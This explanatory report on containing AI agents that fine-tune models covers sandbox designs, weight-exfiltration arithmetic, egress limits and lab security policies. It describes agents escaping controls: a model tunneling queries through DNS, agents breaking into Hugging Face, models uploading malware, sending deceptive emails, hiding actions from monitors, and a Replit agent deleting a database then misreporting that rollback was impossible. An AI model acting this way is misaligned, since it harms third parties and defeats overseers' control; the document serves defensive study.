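Eight out of 11 is a promising result, but the test was small. The tasks weren't a random sample of hidden accidents, and even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to spot, which might not be true in a project with thousands of changing files.

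Another test covered 112 routine tasks, such as reading, copying or deleting a file inside or outside the project. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. Codex completed 100%, Copilot 96% and Gemini 75%. Most of Gemini's failures occurred because its rules blocked paths outside the project. YoloFS reduced the average number of questions to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, the same as Codex. The test program approved every request, so these figures measure interruptions but not the quality of anyone's decisions.

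YoloFS had almost no effect on reading and writing speeds. In a test that repeatedly edited and rebuilt the Linux kernel, it was as fast as the ordinary file system, apart from the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

Model weights would take more time and disk space. When a program first opens an existing file to change part of it, YoloFS copies the whole file into the layer. The test disk read uncached data at 0.5 GB per second, and at that speed copying the 140 GB model would take nearly five minutes. Snapshots could also preserve each overwritten checkpoint. If a training job replaced 140 GB of weights every two hours and the agent did other work in between, the layer could grow by 1.68 TB a day. YoloFS therefore suits the team's code and settings better than its checkpoints, which belong on the scratch disk and in the intake bucket.

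YoloFS stages only files, so it can't hold back a request to delete an object in a bucket. The staging layer is on the same machine as the original files, so a disk fault could destroy both. The tests cover accidents, and none includes an agent that tries to defeat YoloFS.

### Fast rollback with DeltaBox

Restoring files alone may not be enough if a program is still running with the old contents in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that saves and restores both files and memory. Successive states of an agent's work are usually very similar, so DeltaBox stores only the differences. It switches between file layers without disconnecting the file system, and handles memory by combining saved copies of running programs with prepared programs that it can duplicate quickly. Rashidi reports that saving and restoring take less than ten milliseconds.

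At that speed, an agent could save its state before every command. The developers mainly want to speed up agents that try several continuations from the same point and return to the best one. Fine-tuning the whole 70-billion-parameter model would probably benefit much less, for the same reason that its checkpoints gain little from deduplication.

### Airlock's two virtual machines

All these tools depend on rules that some program enforces, and an agent that takes over that program can ignore them. Airlock, a design that Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, addresses this by putting the agent in one hardware-isolated virtual machine and its supervisor, the program that enforces the rules, in another. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own, so all its file and network traffic has to pass through the supervisor's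 machine.

When the agent opens a connection, the supervisor checks the destination against the user's rules and, if they allow it, makes the connection itself. The agent holds only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in approved requests. A file server in the supervisor's machine also checks each file request against a list of paths that the agent may read or write. The team could make the base weights read-only this way, and the rule would still hold even if the agent took over its own machine's kernel.

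The supervisor's machine also sends a log to an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the service has its record. Someone who later took over the supervisor could not rewrite the earlier entries, although the last few seconds of some other kinds of records might be missing. The research team would therefore keep a reliable account of which checkpoints the agent had changed.

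Airlock is designed to work even if the agent fully controls its virtual machine and the host helps the agent. It depends on the processor, its built-in software and everything in the supervisor's machine being sound. The user also has to choose the right rules. If the rules let the agent write to the folder with the finished model, the agent can delete the model.

Abdollahi and colleagues couldn't test the design on the intended hardware because no commercial processor with the necessary Arm security features was available. They checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small, cheap computer board, using software to imitate the missing features, so the results are estimates.

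| Measurement | Cost of Airlock on the board |
|---|---|
| Most file operations | Up to 14% slower |
| Small writes that wait for the disk each time | 35% less throughput; 2.5 times the delay |
| Data transfer between the two machines | 51–70% less throughput |
| Average time for an agent task | 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7 (7% more) |
| The same with the outside log | 95.0 seconds (11% more in total) |

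The task times, which come from 12 tasks with six runs each, rise only slightly because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model. Fine-tuning would be a different kind of load, but the board had no data-centre GPU to test it on. Transfer between the machines need not be a problem, since even the slowest rate, 4.1 gigabits per second, is faster than the team's 1-gigabit connection.

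Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, processor flaws, attacks that only stop the system from working, and wrong answers from the agent. They don't claim to close every hidden channel, such as signals the agent could send through the timing of its actions. They also exclude misuse of a service that the rules allow. If PocketOS had run its agent in Airlock with access to Railway, the request that deleted its database would probably have gone through, because the agent had found a working token in a file.

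Airlock protects memory and traffic, but it doesn't detect when someone who controls the disk replaces its contents with an older copy, which Abdollahi and colleagues call a rollback. Teams use the same operation to recover from accidents, but an attacker could do it without the owner's knowledge, perhaps to bring back a revoked permission or a defective model. To detect this, the researchers tried adding ShieldFS, a system that encrypts the disk and records each new state with an outside service, so that an old copy no longer matches the latest record. On the board, ShieldFS reduced the speed of large reads from 112 to 14 MB per second, mainly because the board's processor has no built-in support for encryption. They expect a much smaller loss on current processors.

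## Can isolation stop an agent from copying the weights out?

A read-only mount doesn't prevent theft, because a program has to read the weights to use them and can then send them over any connection it has. Checksums and version history won't show that this happened, and restoring an old version won't undo it. The team also can't revoke stolen weights as it would a stolen password, because they will run on anybody's machine.

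Some precautions against loss make theft easier. Every backup is another copy to guard, and a visitor could easily steal the portable drive in the team's drawer. The team can encrypt the drive and keep the key somewhere else, but the backup will be unreadable if the key is lost.

The public base weights don't need to be secret, but they do need to be correct, since any model trained from an altered copy could inherit the defect. The team might want to keep its finished model, written examples, evaluation questions and credentials secret. A company that trained its own base model has more to protect. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out that a thief could run stolen weights on other machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards.

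### Queries instead of files

The most reliable defence is to keep the weights off any machine where the agent's commands run. The team can load the model on a separate server that receives the agent's questions and returns answers. This is enough for an agent that tests or compares models, provided the agent can't log in to the server or change the server's code.

An agent that trains a model usually needs direct access to its weights. A training program loads all the weights into GPU memory, works out how to change each one, and saves the result. If the agent writes that program, its code handles every weight. The same is true if the agent merges two models, compresses one or studies its internal workings. Making the original read-only doesn't help here, because the new checkpoints are also secret.

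The team could instead offer training as a service. The agent would choose the datasets and settings, such as how strongly each example changes the weights. A fixed program written by the team would then do the training and return the error figures. The agent would never handle the weights, but it couldn't try a new training method or fix a fault in the program. The service would have to check the settings carefully, because a setting that names a file to load or an address for the results could give the agent access to the weights.

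A compromise is to run the agent's own code next to the weights, without a network connection, and return only a short log. If the service cuts off each log at 1 MB, a program that hides weights in its logs needs 140,000 runs to copy out 140 GB. The evaluation questions shouldn't be on that machine, because they take up only a few megabytes and a handful of runs could leak them.

### Fewer readers

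When something has to read the weights, the team can restrict who gets access and for how long. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These controls make one stolen account less likely to expose the weights.

The research team could require a person to approve each training job before the credential broker issues any credentials. The download program's credential expires after an hour, but the weights it has put on the GPU machine stay readable there until someone wipes the disk.

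OpenAI tightened access in its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company reduced standing privileges (permissions an account holds all the time) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. A shared service can give an agent a path between machines that have no direct connection.

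### Transfer time

The last defence is to limit egress, the data leaving a machine or network. The minimum time for a theft follows from the same sum as the time for a restore. For S bytes at r bits per second, it is

T = 8S / r

seconds. At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), sending the 140 GB model takes 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours. At 1 Mbit/s, it takes about 13 days.

The delay is useful only if someone notices the transfer and stops it. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity. In that hour, a thief could copy 45 GB, nearly a third of the model, at 100 Mbit/s, but only 0.45 GB at 1 Mbit/s. Even at the lower limit, a thief could copy the whole model in two weeks if nobody was watching.

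The research team can't cap all its traffic at 1 Mbit/s. Its training job sends 2,660 GB of checkpoints a day to the intake bucket, an average of 246 Mbit/s. A cap just high enough for that traffic would let a thief copy out the finished model in 76 minutes.

The limits therefore have to depend on the destination. The upload program can send large files to the intake bucket and nowhere else, while the sandbox gets little or no outside access. Allowing connections to the whole storage service would be a mistake, because anyone can rent a bucket there. A malicious web page could give the agent the address of such a bucket and a token to write to it. The limits also have to be enforced outside the agent's machine, as in Airlock, so an agent that takes over the machine can't remove them.

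Secret files can leave a sandbox that has no network access if an outside company runs the agent's language model, because the harness sends that company the output of every command. If the agent prints part of a secret file, the company receives that part. The team can avoid this by running the language model on its own machines or by keeping the most important files where the agent can't read them.

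### What the formula leaves out

A thief could compress the model before sending it. Developers often do this by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of quality. That shrinks the 140 GB model to about 35 GB, which would take a little over three days to send at 1 Mbit/s. At 100 Mbit/s, it would take 47 minutes, which is within the hour that OpenAI's process allows.

Fine-tuned models are easier to steal when the base weights are public, because the thief can download the base model and needs to copy out only the differences. If each difference could be stored in a single bit and still give the thief a useful model, the differences would total 8.75 GB and take about 19 hours to send at 1 Mbit/s. Many teams make theft easier still by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program combines with an unchanged base model. An adapter with 100 million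 weights takes up 200 MB at 2 bytes per weight.

| Stolen data | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 980 GB | 22 hours | 91 days |
| Finished weights | 140 GB | 3.1 hours | 13 days |
| Finished weights, 4 bits each | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 3.2 days |
| Differences from the base, 1 bit each | 8.75 GB | 12 minutes | 19 hours |
| Adapter | 200 MB | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
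| Written examples | 100 MB | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Credential | 1 KB | Under a second | Under a second |

Egress limits protect the largest files best, but the largest files aren't necessarily the most valuable. The written examples cost $200,000, and even the strict limit delays their theft by only 13 minutes.

Using several connections at once shortens all these times. If the team's 32 GPUs are in four machines, each with its own limit of 1 Mbit/s, a thief who uses all four needs a little over three days to copy the finished weights, so the limit should apply to the group's combined traffic. A thief may also stay far below the limit to avoid an alarm, so the team should track the total sent to each destination over weeks as well as the current speed.

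Someone can also copy a model's behaviour without touching its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Twenty thousand answers of 3 KB each come to 60 MB, which takes eight minutes to send at 1 Mbit/s. These transfers are difficult to block because the server is there to answer questions. The copy may be poor on subjects that the questions didn't cover, but it may still be good enough for a thief who wants one particular skill. The team can limit the number of questions per user and return only text, withholding the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible word, because those would give an imitator much more to learn from.

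### RAND's levels and Anthropic's controls

How strict these limits must be depends on who might attack. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the US research institute RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
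| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

The RAND report focused mainly on human attackers. It recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, authorising fewer people to use them, and strengthening the interfaces that people and programs use to access a model.

A year later, Anthropic introduced security measures against a range of attackers similar to that in RAND's third level. These attackers include criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "basic insiders", meaning employees without access to the systems that handle weights. Anthropic excludes insiders with that access and state programmes that specifically target the company. AI agents aren't on either list, although many of the measures would also restrict them.

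Egress limits restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic considers them more unusual and experimental than the other measures. To set them up, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which has already helped it detect attacks. Anthropic expects the limits to eventually be low enough that even an attacker who has largely broken into its systems would find it very hard to steal the weights unnoticed. The limits may also prepare the company for the stricter step of moving the weights to air-gapped networks.

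In May 2025, Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and gave no figure for the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, disputes the measures as a whole. It argues that the corporate espionage teams Anthropic promises to resist include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three companies rent out computers for running AI models, and their staff may have physical access to machines that hold the weights. Anthropic says that it requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing how well the partners' controls work.

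### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI has gone further in isolating its networks, although its main aim is to stop agents from interfering with other people's systems. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes how OpenAI strengthened the containment of its most advanced models during training and testing. Its models now train without access to the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI also considers the live internet unnecessary for "most evaluation". It will keep the policy until its safeguards improve enough to justify wider access, but it hasn't said what improvements that would require.

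The models practise in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large stored and indexed collection of web pages. They still have browsers, programming tools and programs for operating a computer, but can communicate only with approved agents. Cutting off the internet also removes the simplest way to send weights out, provided the cut is complete.

OpenAI's isolation isn't quite complete, because running and monitoring experiments requires some outside connections, the company says, according to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* lists their purposes as metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI gave teams of agents code and configuration details and had them attack isolated copies of its systems. The agents "found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", which gave them limited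 forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since installed software fixes and tightened its network restrictions.

The company's summary on X, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, sounds more reassuring. In it, the company said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. Both statements can be true, but the second depends on the monitors working. According to Diario TI, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.

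An escape on 20 September showed that a small opening can be enough. OpenAI had already built the offline world when a model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The search tool returned nothing useful and the system blocked direct requests to search engines, but the model could still send requests to DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that the model hid its questions in website names and got answers from a public chatbot. Staff received an alert less than 12 minutes after the first answer, and a reviewer began looking at it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, so the model continued for nearly two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

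This model was looking for an answer, but the DNS requests it used could also carry stolen data. Each request contains a website name of up to 253 characters, which can hide roughly 150 bytes. Sending the 140 GB model would take more than 900 million requests, or about three years at ten requests a second and 11 days at a thousand. A short password would fit into a single request. OpenAI now allows DNS requests only for approved names and record types.

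Logs present a similar problem because they have to leave the training system for staff to monitor it. A device that only lets data out can block outside commands, but stolen weights could leave the same way as the logs. The team can restrict logs to a fixed format and a small daily volume. An agent might still hide a few bytes in ordinary-looking figures, but sending a large model that way would take a very long time.

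A strict air gap would remove these connections, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would then have to work at the data centres themselves (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). He doubted that the extra security would justify this. OpenAI's researchers still control experiments remotely, so its system is a form of logical separation.

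### Can a stored web replace the real one?

Anthropic considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully offline, according to the French engineering publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur. A researcher follows unexpected links, fills in search forms and looks up figures that changed that morning, and nobody can store every page such a search might need. A model that trains only on stored pages may therefore learn less about dealing with the real web.

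Even so, Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company has also moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. In one incident behind the decision, an unreleased model submitted a real government form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. The incident supports Anthropic's point that simulations are unreliable, but without a live connection, the failure would have affected only the test.

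The objection matters most to companies that train models to browse the web. The research team's agent is fine-tuning a model on data the team already has, so it can work offline if the team installs the necessary software and manuals in advance. If the agent later needs something from the web, the team can have a second agent look it up on a machine that holds no weights, training data or credentials. Someone can then copy the results into the training sandbox. A web page might still contain hidden instructions to send the model to a stranger, but the second agent couldn't follow them because it has no access to the model. If the instructions were copied into the sandbox along with the results, the first agent couldn't send the model either, because the sandbox is offline.

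## Where does the protection stop?

An offline sandbox limits what a mistaken or deceived agent can send out, but the agent keeps the permissions it needs for its work and can still do that work badly. The research team's agent is allowed to submit checkpoints, so it can submit a bad one, and S3 will store it like any other. If the bad checkpoint passes the promotion tests, the bucket also locks it for a year. If that model has memorised customers' personal details, the team can't delete the copy until the lock ends.

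### Harm within the rules

The promotion tests are the main defence against bad checkpoints, and they work best against large faults. Suppose a defect spoils one answer in 1,000. The chance that none of the questions in a 1,000-question test triggers it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even if the defect shows up, one extra wrong answer won't lower a model's score from 80% to below the 77% pass mark.

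More questions would help with accidental faults but not with planted ones. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) cites BadVLA, an attack on models that control robots. The altered model can still do its normal tasks well but misbehaves when a certain trigger appears. If someone slipped examples with a similar effect into the fine-tuning data, the agent could follow every rule and still produce such a model. The team can reduce this risk by deciding itself which data enters training. It can also offer each new model to a few users first and keep the previous one ready.

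Narrower permissions help with another kind of harm that an agent's permissions allow. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. In CoSAI's example, an agent could call a gym's booking service, but nothing limited whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI wants systems to tie every action to a responsible party, a specific resource and a condition. For the research team, that could mean letting a job add files only under its own run's name and only while the run lasts. A run then couldn't submit work under another run's name, but it could still submit poor work.

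### Damage found too late

Versioning makes an overwrite reversible only while the good version still exists. If the bucket keeps old versions for R days, someone has to notice the damage within R days of the overwrite. As an illustration, assume that the delay before discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m days, which means that hidden damage has the same chance of coming to light on every day. The share of cases the team can recover is then

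P = 1 − e^(−R/m)

| Retention | Recoverable, mean delay 10 days | Recoverable, mean delay 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 21% |
| 30 days | 95% | 63% |
| 90 days | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A team that sets its retention period equal to its average delay therefore loses more than a third of the cases. A team with an average delay of 10 days needs about 46 days of retention to recover 99% of them.

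Nobody has measured these delays for damaged weights, but two incidents in 2026 show that serious problems can go unaddressed for over a month. Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an OpenAI team saw an agent's unauthorised messages in late May but acted only on 4 and 5 July. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered in July that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, with the earliest case dating from April. Both incidents were intrusions, but if files had been overwritten instead, a 30-day rule would have deleted the good versions before anyone acted. The OpenAI team noticed the problem early enough to prevent such a loss, so a team should suspend its lifecycle rules at the first suspicion and investigate afterwards.

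The exponential assumption is also too simple. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users noticed most of the harm immediately, 10% of it later and 8% never. If the late discoveries took 30 days on average, a week of retention would cover about 85% of all cases and 30 days about 89%. No retention period could raise the figure above roughly 93%, because old versions don't help an owner who never learns of the harm.

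Regular checks can protect more than longer retention does. Suppose the team tests its stored models and datasets every week, and each test has an 80% chance of revealing a given fault. Four tests fit into a 30-day retention period, and if they are independent, the chance that all four miss the fault is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If each test has only a 20% chance of finding the fault, the chance that all four miss it is 41%. Repeating the same questions every week would add little, because questions that miss a fault once will probably miss it again.

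The team would pay less than $1 a month to keep a year of daily versions of the written examples, and about $156 a month to keep a year of weekly copies of the finished weights.

Restoring a file doesn't repair what people or programs have made from it. Vanlightly warns in *Remediation* that corrupted data can set off further failures downstream. If an agent mislabels some of the written examples and the team finds out 15 days later, three training runs may have used them. Restoring the old examples takes seconds, but repeating the runs costs $34,560. The team also has to know which runs to repeat, so it should record the dataset's version ID with every checkpoint.

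The agent that caused the damage is a poor choice to repair it. Vanlightly describes how an agent made by the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. An agent that destroyed files because it misunderstood their state may misunderstand it during the repair too, so Vanlightly suggests that recovery may need mechanisms outside the agent.

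### Authority that returns by another route

Many teams define their cloud set-up in infrastructure code, which is a set of text files listing the buckets, permissions and lifecycle rules that should exist. A deployment program with administrator rights then changes the cloud account to match. An agent that edits the files can therefore change rules it has no permission to change directly.

Suppose the research team asks its agent to reduce the storage bill. The agent finds the lifecycle rule and changes 30 days to 1. The deployment program applies the edit that evening, and S3 soon starts to delete most of the old checkpoints, even though nobody has broken into anything and the agent has done what the team asked.

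Retention locks limit the loss, because a lifecycle rule can't remove a locked version. But the same infrastructure code can switch off the bucket's default lock for new files, and the next promoted model would then be stored without one. A small program in the storage account could check daily that the newest file has a lock and alert the team if it doesn't.

The team should also keep the storage account's infrastructure code in a repository that the agent can't change, though the agent can still propose edits for a person to review. A reviewer may overlook one changed number in a 400-line proposal, so a program should flag every change to retention, permissions or logging and require a second reviewer.

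An administrator's login gives an agent the same power with less effort. If an administrator runs a coding agent on the laptop where she is logged in to AWS, its commands can use her session. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) questions how much it helps to restrict an agent's local files when the agent usually also holds tokens for email, cloud services and code repositories. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, because this makes its developers more productive. Anthropic says better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access.

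The best defense is to do administrative work on a separate machine that runs no agents. The most valuable files should also be copied to an account with a different owner, because closing an account deletes even versions locked in compliance mode.

An agent may also be able to edit its own restrictions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes tests in which instructions in a planted text file led Codex to change its own settings. The new settings applied to the whole computer and affected every later session. The team can prevent this by mounting the settings read-only and starting every run from a clean copy of the sandbox.

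A draft scale for rating sandboxes takes such changes into account. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of the software company Coder, describes the scale's strength scores, which run from 0 to 4. A control scores 1 if the confined program can ignore it, 2 if the program can't bypass it but an operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. Most cloud permissions resemble the controls that score 2. They stop the agent only as long as it can't act as the operator, whether through infrastructure code or a borrowed login.

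### Shared parts

A second barrier adds less protection if it depends on the same component as the first. Suppose each barrier has a 1% chance of failing during a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. If both barriers rely on one login service that has a 0.5% chance of failing and opening them together, that chance rises to at least 0.5%. This is at least 50 times the risk with independent barriers, and at least half the risk of having one barrier.

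Containers on one machine share a kernel, and virtual machines share a processor and a hypervisor. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Internal services, such as the login service, the log collector and the package cache, are easier to overlook because they don't look like part of the sandbox. The package cache keeps copies of software so that sandboxes don't have to download it from the internet.

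In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal tests had got past the controls meant to isolate them and broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. The intrusion shows that a service shared by many sandboxes is part of each sandbox's boundary. Green, quoted by Willison, points out that agents in separately isolated sandboxes could leave instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed the recipients' behavior.

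The research team can make its package cache read-only for agents and have a separate job fill it, or give each run its own copy and delete that copy afterwards. The team has already limited each job to reading its own run's checkpoints, so one agent can't use the intake bucket to pass files to another. The credential broker and the storage service are still shared. The portable drive in the drawer depends on neither, so it is worth having even though it is always a little out of date.

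Researchers have also proposed replacing the shared layers with stronger ones. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard describes Guillotine, a design by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali for a virtual machine monitor made to hold powerful AI models. It would be air-gapped, use hardware to enforce its limits, and have fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant. The design would suit a laboratory that tests dangerous models better than a team that rents GPUs by the hour.

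### Broken boundaries and missing ones

In some of the 2026 incidents that news reports described as escapes, no barrier was keeping the agents in. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as different classes of failure. OpenAI's agents got through a boundary by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. According to Anthropic's test instructions, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. Claude treated the real companies it found as part of the exercise. Meta confirmed a similar mistake in August, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

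The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A team needs timely updates, fewer shared services and several independent barriers to protect against unknown flaws. A missing boundary is much easier to find. If Anthropic or its partner had tried to open an ordinary web page from inside the test environment, they would have seen at once that the connection worked.

Singh and colleagues offer a way to decide what a team may claim about a sandbox. They describe one as

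S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

For the research team, U is the fine-tuning agent under test, E is the environment of files and GPUs, and B is the boundary formed by mounts and network rules. C is the set of inputs and disturbances the team can vary, M is the monitoring, and I is the means of intervening, such as a stop command. A is the preserved evidence, and R is the remaining risk.

On this view, a team that claims an agent was contained needs both a description of the setup and a saved record from the run showing that the controls were active. A configuration file that specifies a read-only mount describes the setup, but it doesn't show that the mount was read-only during a particular run. Someone may have started the run with an older file, or the sandbox may have failed to start.

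Singh and colleagues also propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim can be rated no higher than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Suppose the team claims that the agent never left its sandbox. On a scale from 0 to 4, it rates the mount 4, the network block 3 and the log only 1, because the agent could have edited it. The claim then rates 1 at most, whereas averaging the ratings would give 2.7 and hide the weakness of the log.

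The team can collect much of this evidence automatically. Before each run, the launch program can try, from inside the sandbox, to write to `/models/base`, connect to an outside address and request a token from the cloud machine. It can also try to delete a dummy file by version ID, using the download program's credential. If any of these four attempts succeeds, the run shouldn't start. Repeating them during and after the run would reveal a setting that changed after the first check. The results should be kept in storage that the agent can't write to, like the outside log in Airlock.

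These attempts test only the routes that somebody thought of, so they can't rule out an unknown flaw. A checksum can show that the base weights were the same before and after a run, but the agent may still have been able to change them.

Outsiders have much less evidence to work with. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their incidents were plausible and commended the companies for publishing them, but said that the public couldn't fully verify them. He understood why a company might not want to publish a detailed description of its sandbox. A record that an independent reviewer can inspect in confidence would partly address that concern.

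### Effects outside the store

Version history covers only the files in the store. Vanlightly gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, which nobody can undo once the recipient has read it. A refund or an apology may reduce the harm, but each is a new action whose success depends on other people.

During Anthropic's tests, for example, one of its models uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Automated scanners had it removed about an hour later, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, according to Willison. Deleting the package stopped further downloads but didn't help the 15 systems that had already run it.

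An agent can cause such effects without getting past any boundary. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested an agent running Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it full internet access. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent exploited no flaw in its sandbox. The agent submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and sent deceptive emails to two developers. The project's owner rejected the code because Sinan Can Demir, a student unconnected to the test, recognised it as malicious and warned the owner. The institute's preliminary investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

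A leak of secrets can be only partly undone, at best. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes users of the agent OpenClaw who had exposed its control page to the internet. According to the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, a misconfigured page lets outsiders read every credential the agent uses, impersonate its owner and copy months of private messages. The owner can end the access by revoking the credentials, but the outsiders keep the messages they copied.

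Any control on these effects has to come before the action. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends explicit authorisation for external and destructive actions, but warns that asking people to approve everything leads to fatigue. An agent could therefore edit scratch files freely but need approval to publish a package. A delay can also help. Holding outgoing emails for 30 minutes gives the owner time to stop a batch that shouldn't go out.

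The simplest control is to leave out tools that the job doesn't require. The fine-tuning agent doesn't need email or a publishing account, but it may need to spend money on renting GPUs. If it mistakenly starts 320 GPUs instead of 32 on a Friday evening and nobody notices for 63 hours, the bill is $60,480. A spending limit that the agent can't raise would cap the loss, which versioned storage would do nothing to reduce.

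### Is a sandbox enough for a capable agent?

After the incidents of 2026, people disagreed about whether better sandboxes would solve the problem. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, addressed the question in September and said he was mostly refereeing other people's arguments. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes the two main camps.

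Many AI safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. They expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and escapes to do more damage as agents become more capable. On this view, a sandbox only delays an agent that keeps looking for a way out.

Many security specialists think the companies neglected basic precautions. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes an openly published model from 2025 could have escaped and attacked most networks in the same way, given suitable software around it. He thinks the events surprise only people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. The head of Coder likewise argues the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox.

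AI as Normal Technology agrees that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but argues that controlling agents is still not a solved problem, because the methods have to improve as the agents do. It calls for companies to be liable for what their agents do, and for more investment in research, usable tools and organisational changes that ensure people adopt them.

Neither view fully fits the evidence. Trail of Bits found that an ordinary virtual machine doesn't provide secure containment, which counts against the view that ordinary precautions are enough. But that finding applies to off-the-shelf products, and a machine with fewer features would offer fewer ways in. The alignment view fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's, where the model relied on its instructions' description of the environment and a working network block would have prevented the harm.

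Neither camp's remedy is complete for agents whose work requires contact with other people. Green observes that OpenAI's agents supplied both halves of a computer worm, a program that spreads from one system to the next. One half is a message that takes control of an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the message on. Personal assistants that share email and documents could do the same as the agents that shared a package cache. Even if each assistant ran in a perfect sandbox, the harmful message would arrive through a channel that its owner had opened deliberately.

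In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask for both kinds of work. According to InfoCom, they call on organisations to start by disconnecting models with hacking abilities from the internet, which OpenAI's offline training partly does. For models that stay connected, they want the range of permitted actions to reflect how poorly anyone can yet predict what the models will do.
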